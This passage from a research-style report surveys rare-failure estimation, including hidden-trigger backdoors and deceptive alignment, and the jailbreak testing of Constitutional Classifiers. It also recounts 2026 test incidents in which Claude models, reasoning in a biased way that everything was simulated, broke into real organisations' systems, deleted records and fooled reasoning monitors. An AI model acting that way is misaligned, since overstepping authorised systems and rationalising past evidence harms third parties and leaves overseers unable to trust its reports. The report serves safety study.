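| Share of queries likely to elicit a key word | 100,000 | Factor of 6 | Factor of 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one harmful sentence | 500,000 | Factor of 20 | Factor of 330 |

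A factor of 50 is a large error, although the probabilities in the first row were mostly tiny. The tail method came within a factor of ten of the highest probability in 72% of forecasts. It underestimated that probability, the more dangerous error, in 34% of forecasts, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. At most, these experiments extrapolated to about 1,000 times the number of queries tested, as in going from 1,000 queries to a million. A forecast from 1,000 queries to billions would go much further.

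The probability of one fixed sentence leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues therefore drew 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted those containing a key word. The typical forecasting error for the worst query fell to a factor of about 1.5. But a query scores above zero only if at least one of its sampled answers contains the word, so Jones and colleagues were forecasting a failure that had already appeared in their tests.

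The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying the model's weights elsewhere. Jones and colleagues varied the instructions that set up the assistant and forecast the highest probability that the model would choose the bad option. The average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal method. Developers most need a forecast when no test instructions have pushed the probability above 50%, and in those cases the errors rose to 14 points for the method and 18 for the log-normal one. A model's choices on such questions may not match what it does when it acts freely.

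### Measuring rare answers with fewer samples

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of any answer that an automated judge classifies as harmful, rather than of one fixed sentence. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its *activations*, the numbers it computes internally. They then sample answers from this version and reweight them to match the original model's probabilities. This is importance sampling, which testers of self-driving cars also use with staged dangers. It takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples than asking the original model repeatedly, and 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outside testers can't use it on most commercial models.

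The study also shows that testing one answer per request can miss failures. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, the judge marked 1.6% of the answers as harmful. When the model was sampled 10,000 times per request, the judge marked at least one answer as harmful for 74% of the requests. Some of these may be the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one for 63% of requests, even if the model never failed.

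Angell and colleagues used their estimates from 30% of a set of reworded requests to predict the worst case among the other 70%, with good results. This was easier than forecasting real use, because the second set was only 2.3 times as large as the first and the random split put rewordings of the same request in both.

Other researchers are trying to do without an unsafe version of the model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) samples from the original model but pauses it partway through writing, groups the unfinished answers, and devotes more of the remaining samples to the informative ones. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) called the analysis of rare events in language models "still in its infancy" in February, and the weighted-ensemble paper still described it as at an early stage in October.

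### When the tail forecast fails

All these forecasts assume that the test queries come from the same distribution as the queries in use. Jones and colleagues met this condition by drawing both from one pool. Even then, the extrapolation can fail if the worst queries differ in kind from those in the test.

Suppose one medical question in 10,000 comes with a lab report in unfamiliar units, and the assistant approves a dangerous combination in 10% of these cases. A test of 1,000 questions has a 90% chance of containing no such report. In that case, the reports are part of the unseen mass, and the ten highest scores carry no information about them. A million questions would include about 100 such reports and produce about ten extra failures, more than the six in the forecast.

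Elicitation probabilities can also differ greatly between nearly identical queries. Angell and colleagues found that an ordinary rewording of one request for ways to spread xenophobia raised Phi-4's chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. A new group of users could therefore change the risk by phrasing the same requests differently.

Jones and colleagues reply that past queries should often represent future ones, and that developers can build tests from earlier use or a small trial release. They admit that a trial doesn't cover changes over time and leave shifts in use for later research. They also suggest recalculating the highest elicitation probability during deployment. In the example above, that probability should reach one in 100 by the 10,000th question, when the chance that a failure has already happened is only about 6%. That would be a useful warning, but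 the first question with an unfamiliar lab report could still cause a failure.

The forecasts cover attackers who send queries without learning from the replies. If an attacker searches deliberately, the number of queries no longer predicts the risk. An attacker who finds the worst of a million queries can send it again, and if each attempt has a 32% chance of success, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is about 68%. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt.

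Jones and colleagues also considered having testers search for failures instead of forecasting them. Testers may find failures too rare to occur in use, or miss real ones by looking in the wrong place. Jones and colleagues recommend weighing the two methods' assumptions against each other. Forecasts can also guide a search. When they used forecasts to choose between a cheap and an expensive model for writing attacks, they chose correctly 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the options differed by more than a hundredfold, they were right 79% of the time.

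A failure with a hidden trigger is harder to forecast. Hilton (2025) describes, in *Low probability estimation*, a model that checks whether the year is 2032, behaves perfectly if it isn't, and does something completely different if it is. The model's elicitation probabilities on today's queries might all be negligible, with nothing in their tail to suggest the change. Jones and colleagues' method would miss this failure however many ordinary queries the testers used.

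### Estimating an output too rare to sample

Hilton works at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which hopes to find such failures by examining the model's internals. *Low-probability estimation* is the task of estimating the probability of a bad event in a model's behaviour when the event is too rare to expect in the available number of samples. Both the event and the distribution of inputs must be precisely defined. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* presents this as a possible technique against worst-case behaviour, including *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well only until it detects an opportunity to misbehave.

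In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested several estimation methods on small transformers (the standard design for language models) with one, two or four layers. The inputs were strings of independently chosen tokens. As a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe, they used the event that the model ranked a chosen token, such as "tree", as the most likely to come next. The true probabilities of these events ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Each method could use about as much computing power as running the model 100,000 times. Wu and Hilton found the true probabilities by running it over four billion times.

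Two of the methods search for inputs that produce the target token. One uses the model's gradients, which estimate the effect of small changes, to find input tokens that appear to make the target more likely, and then samples those tokens more often. The other repeatedly swaps tokens in an input, also guided by gradients. Both then correct for having made the target more common, as in importance sampling. If the search finds no input that produces the target, the estimate is zero.

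The main alternative, *quadratic logit decomposition*, extrapolates from the model's final activations. It splits each activation into two parts, one along a direction linked to the target token and the other containing the remainder, then combines every first part with every remainder. Suppose the model outputs "tree" only when both parts are unusual, and each is unusual in one input in 10,000. If they are independent, both are unusual in one input in 100 million. A sample of 100,000 inputs would contain about ten unusual examples of each part but almost certainly no input with both. Recombining the parts gives 10 billion pairs, of which about 100 produce "tree", so the method correctly estimates the probability as 1 in 100 million. It uses sorting to avoid checking every pair.

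The method works only to the extent that the two parts are independent. If they occurred together ten times as often as they would by chance, the estimate would be ten times too low. If they never occurred together, the method would predict a failure that can't happen.

In the 2024 experiments, both search methods beat quadratic logit decomposition, which beat ordinary sampling and a simpler method that fitted a bell curve. Accuracy varied widely between input distributions.

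### Results since 2024

The search methods look worse under a more recent scoring method. Wu and Hilton's measure of error is infinite when a method estimates zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that nobody would have those probabilities in practice, and they repeated the comparison with a measure that stays finite at zero. The search methods often estimated zero for the rarest tokens, while quadratic logit decomposition tended to overestimate their probabilities.

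Parulekar and Liu also tried a method that reaches a rare event in stages. It starts with many activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, copies them, and varies the copies at random without letting any fall below the level already reached. If a tenth of the activations are kept at each stage, eight stages give an estimated probability of one in 100 million. The method assumes a distribution of activations, so some of the extreme activations it finds may not correspond to any real text.

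When over- and underestimates counted about equally, this method beat all earlier methods on the one- and four-layer models and tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, quadratic logit decomposition did better than the new method because it tended to overestimate. An overseer trying to prevent a catastrophe might prefer overestimates, though quadratic logit decomposition might not produce them on other models. Parulekar and Liu say that their estimates can't certify a model as safe, and that nobody has tested whether the results hold for models of modern size.

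ARC has meanwhile turned to simpler networks. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied *multilayer perceptrons* (MLPs), basic neural networks with no language ability. Their method starts from a mathematical description of the inputs, including their averages and how they vary together, and calculates how each layer changes that description, without running any sample inputs through the network.

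Using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples, the method estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. With the same computation, ordinary sampling would usually produce no such events and give an estimate of zero. The new method beat the alternatives down to probabilities of roughly one in 50 million. But these networks had random weights. Training gives a network structure that the method doesn't account for, and Wu and colleagues leave trained networks as an open problem. Solving it could let developers train a model to avoid a rare disaster that never occurred in its training data.

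### Finding a hidden trigger

To catch the 2032 model by ordinary testing, testers would have to write documents that convince it the year is 2032. An intelligent model might notice an inconsistency, such as the wrong president. Hilton proposes randomising the details that testers can't predict. They then need only a distribution in which some documents would be convincing, and the estimator estimates how likely the model is to fail on a document drawn from it.

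Suppose a model misbehaves only if three internal checks all pass, and each passes in one random document in 1,000. If the checks are independent, all three pass in one document in a billion. Testers could see each check pass separately in a few thousand documents, and an estimator that accounted for how the checks combine could multiply the three probabilities. Developers could then train the model to lower the estimated probability.

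In 2032, however, real documents would pass all three checks together, and the model might misbehave almost every time, so the estimate of one in a billion would not be a forecast of harm. An estimator that uses only the model may have no way to find the connection between the checks, because that connection lies in the world that produces the documents. When an audience member asked why the test distribution should represent the dangerous one, Hilton replied that any kind of adversarial training has this problem, because testers must always think of plausible situations, but he was unsure that this was a good answer.

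Some triggers may be impossible to find by search. A *hash function* turns any text into a string of digits that is easy to calculate but very hard to work backwards from. A model could fail only on texts whose hash starts with a long run of zeros, and testers might never find one. Hilton suggests defining the distribution indirectly, as all texts with such a hash, and having the estimator reason about it without an example. None of the estimators in these experiments can do that.

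ARC's broader hope is the *matching sampling principle*, a conjecture that a method reasoning from a system's structure can estimate anything that sampling can, at least as well. Hilton adds that the method may need "advice" pointing out a hidden structure, such as a backdoor planted in a model. Wu and colleagues expect that a record of how the model was trained could supply this advice for trained networks, although someone who had planted a backdoor would have reason to withhold it.

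Another audience member doubted that real threats would come from a single input, because an AI system acts over many steps. Hilton agreed that a practical method would have to follow the model through its own outputs and tool use, and called this "scarily ambitious".

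## Classifiers for a short list of dangerous subjects

Methods for estimating rare failures are mostly experimental, but AI companies already run filters against some of the failures they fear most. A *classifier* is a model that sorts text into categories, such as harmful and harmless. Anthropic runs classifiers that detect dangerous requests on a few subjects, such as biological weapons, and let almost everything else through. These classifiers are the clearest commercial example of oversight concentrated on safety-critical cases.

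### Redwood's injury classifier

*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, covers an even narrower subject. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth, and a classifier had to reject the fourth if it introduced an injury to any character. The researchers used injury, which ordinary people could recognise, as a stand-in for catastrophe.

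The researchers first trained the classifier on about 166,000 labelled examples from fan fiction, most of them harmless. They then used *adversarial training*, in which people search for inputs that a model gets wrong and developers train the model on them. Over three rounds, contractors wrote such inputs by hand, then a language model reworded them, and then contractors searched for more with an editing tool. This produced about 19,000 more training examples.

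The final classifier rejected any sentence it rated as having more than about a 0.2% chance of involving injury. This threshold also rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences, but the language model could write replacements, and readers liked the filtered stories about as much as unfiltered ones.

| Measure | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
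| Average time to find a failure without it | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed in a random test | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

Attacking the classifier took twice as long, but its performance on ordinary text didn't change. Although the researchers had paid people to label 100,000 examples, the random test was too small to detect much. It found two misses in 2,447, which is consistent with a miss rate anywhere from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 340.

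Redwood Research later wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that it had fallen well short of its aim of building a system that never failed as far as anyone could tell. It regretted the positive tone of its first announcement. After the paper came out, one researcher took about 40 minutes to find a grossly violent sentence that the classifier accepted.

The team suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise the contractors' style. Many contractors had reused a few simple tactics, and most of their examples were borderline injuries, so the classifier itself had little data on the worst injuries. Training on more failures helped mainly with failures of the same kind. The team had used small models and retrained them too rarely, so it didn't conclude that adversarial training can't work.

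### How Constitutional Classifiers work

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, applied filters to the danger that Anthropic's models might help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Sharma and colleagues concentrated on *universal* jailbreaks, which work on the vast majority of questions in a subject.

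They reasoned that a novice would need detailed and reliable answers to many questions. Suppose making a weapon takes ten steps, and an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer about each one, which is roughly how well their best tester did. The chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. This assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker can't try again or find the missing answers elsewhere.

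Anthropic builds the classifiers in four stages:

1. Staff write a *constitution*, a list of allowed and forbidden content in plain language. For example, it allows explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals.
2. A language model without safety training writes questions in each category, with harmful and harmless answers.
3. Software translates, rewords and disguises these examples to make the data more varied. The developers add ordinary harmless questions so that the classifiers don't learn to block too much.
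4. The developers train one classifier to check the user's prompt and another to check the answer. After each token, the output classifier estimates the chance that the complete answer will be harmful, and it stops the answer if this gets too high.

Synthetic data can supply requests that a random sample would mostly miss, as long as the constitution covers them. If a new danger appears, staff can add a rule and generate examples within days or weeks instead of waiting for real ones.

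### The 2025 evaluation

Sharma and colleagues tested two versions in different ways. For the prototype, they invited 405 people to find a universal jailbreak and offered up to $15,000 for one. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). The testers had to get answers to ten forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

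None of the testers' 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, though nine succeeded on more than six. When answers had to be fully detailed, no report succeeded on more than five, and the best tester succeeded on six across all of their reports. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical.

The team then built a version for chemical weapons that used less compute and had a longer list of allowed content. They tested it on 5,681 computer-generated attacks of kinds they had kept out of the training data.

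| Measure | Without classifiers | With classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 86% | 4.4% |
| Refusals of ordinary traffic | Baseline | 0.38 percentage points higher |
| Computing cost | Baseline | 23.7% higher |

Sharma and colleagues give the success rate only as below 5%; the exact figure comes from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

Testing the classifiers on new kinds of attack partly addresses Redwood's worry about its own results, because the classifiers couldn't have learned to recognise those exact disguises. However, the same team devised both the training data and the test. The human testers also spent their thousands of hours attacking a different version from the cheaper one, which had the low refusal rate. Anthropic reports that a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to find faults, later turned up one universal jailbreak against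 the first generation.

The danger of a 4.4% success rate also depends on how the successes are distributed. If every attempt had an independent 4.4% chance, an attacker would probably succeed on a question within 16 attempts. If a few techniques always worked and the rest never did, an attacker who found one of them would succeed every time. Sharma and colleagues checked for the worst case of this second kind, a single disguise that worked on all ten questions, and found none.

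The classifiers also caught more attacks when they were trained on more data or used larger models. That is encouraging for developers who can generate more data, but it suggests that gaps in the data caused some of the failures.

### A cheaper second generation

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the separate filters with classifiers that read the question and answer together. To save money, they added a *probe*, a small calculation on the protected model's activations. The probe screens every exchange and sends about 5.5% to a larger classifier. OpenAI has similarly used a fast classifier to pick out conversations about biology for closer inspection.

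The testers now had eight questions. An attack counted as a high-risk failure if it got more than five of them answered with at least half the detail a model without safeguards would give.

| System | Attempts | High-risk failures | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for both sides | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
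| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

(The system in the top row is a newer build of the 2025 design, with a lower refusal rate than the original.)

The probe system clearly costs much less than the separate filters, adding only about 1% to the cost of running a model. The improvement in safety is less certain. If the probe system failed as often as the separate filters, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk failures on average, but there would still be about a 12% chance of one or none.

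Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the probe system in an estimated 1,736 hours. Participants in the bounty programme also found none for the system with a small and a larger classifier, but expert testers outside the programme found one, using automated tools and a lot of effort. One group's failure to find a jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that a more capable group would also fail.

### Safeguards on the strongest models of 2026

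In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable model for general use. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) reports that the model has classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and *distillation* (training another model on its outputs). When a classifier flags a request, a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this happens in under 5% of sessions on average. Before the release, outside testers found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing.

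Three days later, the US government restricted foreign access to the model after Amazon researchers reported a way past its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone until July 1. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that much weaker models could produce the same results, so the bypass had exposed no unusual danger. It trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also causes more false alarms during routine coding, as Poireault notes in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026).

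The 99% figure applies to a technique that Anthropic already knew about. To protect against unknown techniques, Anthropic uses a *safety margin*, deliberately blocking many requests that are probably harmless. An attacker who gets slightly past the boundary then usually reaches something harmless. Anthropic still thinks it is probably impossible to make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

A wide margin also blocks harmless questions. At first, Fable 5's classifiers blocked almost all questions about biology. A weaker model would probably have answered the patient with failing kidneys who asked whether two medicines are safe together instead. If that model was more likely to miss the lab result, the protection against weapons would have put the patient at greater risk.

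In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology constitution in more detail and retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that biology-related transfers to the weaker model fell by about 85%, and that questions about lab results should be among those that benefit. The classifier still blocks professional work in fields such as virology and toxicology, where the same knowledge can help or harm. For instance, the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom.

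Fable 5.2, released in November, also has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and vetted organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer restrictions (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Early tests showed about 55% fewer unnecessary blocks than in Fable 5.1 (Business Today, *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*).

### Attackers at the boundary

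This slice meets the first condition for an acceptable gap better than most. Experts knew that biological weapons were dangerous long before language models existed, and a classifier can recognise most requests for help with them, although it is hard to classify requests where research and misuse look alike.

Someone who wants a weapon will keep rewording a request until one version gets past the classifier. If the classifier's training data lack some kind of request, it may wrongly score such a request as harmless, and the four steps from missing data to harm can then happen in the classifier itself.

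This search is getting faster. In October 2026, Anthropic compared an automated attacker with the people in its bug bounties, using eight questions and three generations of its biological-weapons classifiers. The automated attacker matched or beat the best human result in all 24 combinations, and it took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks or months. The study measured the attacker only against human results, so the classifiers may still have blocked the most dangerous details. But an attacker with good software may need only a few days to match thousands of hours of human testing. Developers can use the same software to find failures first and retrain on them.

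Anthropic supplements the classifiers with other layers of defense, including later analysis of conversations, access controls and a rapid response to new jailbreaks, according to its February 2026 risk report. It assesses the danger from publicly known universal jailbreaks separately. The added layers shorten the time between a failure and its repair, which helps a great deal against an attacker who needs weeks of answers but very little against one who needs a single answer.

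A classifier also can't catch anything while it's switched off, however good its training data. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the biological-weapons classifiers didn't run on 133 million chats with Anthropic's contractors from May 2025 to April 2026.

### What the list leaves out

Most harmful uses of AI fall outside these subjects. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Besides cyberattacks, biology and distillation, it covers influence operations, surveillance, fraud and conventional weapons. The classifiers' list also leaves out honest mistakes, such as bad advice to the kidney patient.

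The case for accepting this is that these harms are usually smaller or easier to reverse. A bank can refund a victim of fraud, and a developer can close the fraudster's account and improve the model before many more people lose money, but nobody can recall an engineered disease once it has spread. Many of the smaller harms are also hard to recognise from one conversation, since a fraudulent email may look just like a real one. A classifier for them would miss many of them or block a lot of honest work.

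Adding subjects also increases refusals. If each new subject raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, as the 2025 chemical-weapons classifiers did, twenty subjects would raise them by up to 7.6 points. At the second generation's rate of 0.05%, twenty subjects would add at most one point, so extra refusals are now a weaker reason to keep the list short.

The first argument against a short list is that harms left off it, though small one at a time, can be larger in total than the harms on it. As an invented example, suppose one conversation in a million helps a fraudster steal $1,000. A service with a billion conversations a day would then contribute to losses of $365 million a year. By comparison, a trillion-dollar disaster with a yearly chance of one in 10,000 has an expected cost of $100 million a year, though it deserves extra weight because nobody could undo it.

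Some of them can't be reversed either. If a government uses AI to identify a dissident, closing the government's account won't get the dissident out of prison.

The list also depends on developers noticing new dangers in time. The tests in 2025 covered weapons of mass destruction, and by June 2026 Anthropic had added cybersecurity and distillation for its strongest model. These classifiers mainly detect people seeking dangerous help, so they may miss accidents like those that ROGUE-AI recreated, most of which involved no attacker.

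## The 2026 break-ins during cybersecurity tests and the risk report before them

Anthropic's classifiers look for people seeking dangerous help, but a model can also do harm that nobody asked for. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, judged that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' *misalignment* (behaviour that goes against what their developers want) was low as of July. The previous rating was "very low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic raised it because Claude models had recently broken into real organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to have no internet connection.

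Anthropic disclosed three of these incidents on July 30, before it published the report. It disclosed the fourth on September 9, when it also judged the models' behaviour more harshly than it had in July.

### The argument for low risk

Anthropic supports its rating with eight claims. In them, it distinguishes *pervasive* misalignment, which would show up in most situations, from *context-dependent* misalignment, which would show up only in some. Anthropic thinks its models are very unlikely to have severe pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about. It bases this judgment on its experience with earlier models and with adversarially designed training, the way it trained these models, and its tests of their alignment.

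Ordinary testing is much better at finding pervasive misalignment than rare misalignment. A model that misbehaves in one situation in ten has about a 0.5% chance of passing 50 varied tests, while one that misbehaves only in a very rare situation will probably pass thousands.

Anthropic makes a weaker claim about severe context-dependent misalignment. It argues that the expected harm is low, partly because safeguards would limit the damage, but not that such misalignment is very unlikely. It also acknowledges that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. The break-ins are mostly relevant to this part of the argument, because they happened in a kind of situation Anthropic had never tested.

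### What happened in the four incidents

All four tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into another computer on a fictional network and retrieve a secret called the flag. An outside company, Irregular, built all of them. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left access open. The instructions also didn't say which systems the model was allowed to attack. As is usual in tests of hacking ability, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models.

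| Model | How it described the real systems | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise | Took over an outside machine and viewed one person's personal information |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company that it was allowed to attack | Downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
| Internal research model | A replica of the internet, with other contestants' targets | Broke into unrelated organisations' systems |
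| Claude Mythos 5 | A simulated internet | Published a malicious software package and entered a security company's database |

Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four separate runs, so the incidents cover seven runs in total. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of work. Fifteen outside systems installed Mythos 5's package, but Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them. The public repository removed the package within an hour.

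At least two of the models had no legitimate way left to finish. Opus 4.6 had accidentally disabled its own target and tried and failed eight times to leave the task, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*. The research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model searched for it. When Anthropic replayed that moment and gave the model a command for ending a broken task, the model stopped within four turns every time.

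Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents, in which their models entered real companies' systems during tests (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, August 2026; The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, September 2026).

### The evidence that the models discounted

In July, Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written. It now attributes the incidents to two kinds of misalignment: *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and *recklessness*, in which it keeps pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

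To measure the bias, Anthropic took the results that Mythos 5 had received from its tools and showed them one at a time to fresh copies of the same model. The copies rated 79% of the results as probably coming from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised only about 1% as signs of the real internet. For the research model, which had spent a long time investigating whether its surroundings were real, the figures were 66% and 31%.

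These gaps may overstate the bias. The instructions had said there was no internet access, so the models had good reason to expect a simulation, and a good simulation would produce results that looked real. But enough evidence should outweigh that initial belief. Suppose a model starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each result is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Ten independent results would bring the odds to about even, and twenty would make them about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the real internet. Mythos 5 took almost 1,900 actions. Its results weren't independent, since one elaborate simulation could explain many of them, but Mythos 5 never tested that explanation systematically.

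A second experiment is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on what Mythos 5 should have concluded. Anthropic replayed the moment just before the model committed to publishing the package, with and without extra signs that the internet was real. The signs raised the share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%. Yet the model went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without them, so its stated belief in a simulation doesn't explain what it did.

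When Mythos 5 was told outright that the system was live on the public internet, it never published the package by the original route, though in 22% of replays it searched for a simulated way to publish it. A reminder of which systems it was allowed to touch also worked, but the effect weakened as the model continued. It stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since then.

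The other models behaved differently. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise, because the real and fictional companies had the same name. Clues that nobody had authorised the attack made Opus 4.7 much less likely to continue.

The research model stopped by itself when it recognised a real company's name, but this may have been luck. In replays from that point, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every ten actions gave it another independent 5.5% chance of backing off, the chance that it would still be going after 100 actions would be 57%. If the replays that continued past ten actions would never have backed off, the chance would be 94.5%. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

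Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. The output contained some signs that Mythos 5 had doubts it didn't write down, but such output can include made-up details, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

The assessment did not find the most alarming kinds of behaviour. Each model worked alone on its assigned task, and none tried to hide what it had done. Anthropic had already seen milder versions of both problems. For example, Claude Fable 5 had made excuses for price-fixing in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical.

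### Misconfiguration and misalignment

One could still argue that the misconfiguration was the real cause. According to Nathan Calvin, whose list of criticisms thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were best understood that way and later walked the letter back. Anthropic still believes that the incidents wouldn't have happened if the tests had been properly isolated.

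That is probably true, but the break-ins needed both an open connection and a model that would keep attacking once it was through. A separate incident shows that this behaviour doesn't depend on a mistake in the set-up. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which the testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and it took unauthorised actions on the live internet.

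### Safeguards in the wrong place

Anthropic already listed cybersecurity as a dangerous subject and had built safeguards for it. It tested these safeguards on the records of the three main incidents. Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers would have blocked all three, and the classifiers that block dangerous actions by Anthropic's coding agents would have blocked two.

The safeguards were off because everyone involved assumed that a sealed test couldn't hurt anyone. In the slice formula, the failure rate doesn't matter if the loss from a failure is zero, and testers who want to measure hacking ability have good reason to remove anything that limits it. With the open connection, the loss was no longer zero, though nothing else had changed. The overseers had picked the right subject but drawn its boundary in the wrong place, so making the marked part safer would not have helped, as in the earlier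 boundary calculation.

The two layers of protection were also less independent than they looked. Suppose isolation fails in one test in 1,000, and the classifiers miss one attack in 1,000. If both layers are on and fail independently, an attack gets past them one time in a million. If the testers turn the classifiers off because the test is isolated, an attack gets through one time in 1,000.

Testing the models before release didn't reveal the problem either. Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and couldn't be solved within the permitted systems. It has now built one, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

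The newer models' results are hard to interpret because the models acted harmfully only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in this test. A model that would attack only simulated systems gets the same score as one that would also attack real ones.

A random audit would probably have missed the original incidents. Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and six of them, about one in 23,500, belonged to the three incidents it found. An auditor who read 3,000 random runs from that set would have had an 88% chance of seeing none of the six. The average of one in 23,500 is also a poor guide to what Mythos 5 does in the bad situation, since it failed about 80% of the time in the replica.

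Anthropic's first search missed the fourth incident. The company later had software scan about 481 million records for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the software flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Overseers can search on that scale once they know what they are looking for, but such a search finds harm after it has happened.

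Monitoring during a run could stop an attack earlier. Anthropic says its new monitors, which can block a model's actions as it works, reliably catch this behaviour. Other monitors, which read the model's reasoning afterwards, caught the other incidents but missed Mythos 5's because, after reading its reasoning, they also concluded that everything was simulated. An overseer that relies on the model's own account can therefore fail when that account is biased.

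### Whether a faulty reward caused the behaviour

Three of the four steps from missing data to harm are clear in these incidents. Anthropic's tests had not covered the situation, the models reached it, and real organisations were harmed. Nobody has shown the remaining step, that a proxy reward was wrong in that situation and trained the models to act as they did.

The behaviour resembles reward hacking. Finding the flag is meant to measure skill at a permitted exercise, and a model that attacks a stranger's computer to find it is pursuing the measure rather than what the testers want. Coding agents that rewrite their tests do something similar, and in their case researchers can identify the score that rewards it. But a model could also learn this persistence from training tasks that were all scored correctly, if persisting was right in every one. It would then have generalised badly to a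 situation where it should have stopped.

Anthropic looked for the origin of the biased reasoning in training and found no single cause. Some reinforcement-learning runs contained biased reasoning, but it didn't become more common as training went on, which suggests that the training tasks weren't directly rewarding it. Adding more alignment exercises reduced it, so training can weaken the habit, but this result is compatible with either origin. To tell the two origins apart, researchers could train two copies of a model, correct a suspected scoring error for only one, and compare how the copies behave in the replica.

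### Replaying incidents with and without the hazard

The ROGUE-AI replications of November 2026 test whether a particular hazard in a model's surroundings produces the harm, though they can't examine the model's training. One replicates a 2025 incident in which a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database. In the offline version, the software's tests use the live database, so an agent that runs them to check its work wipes the data. In the matched control, the tests use a temporary database. Current models destroyed the live data in about half of the sessions with the hazard and in none of the 15 control sessions.

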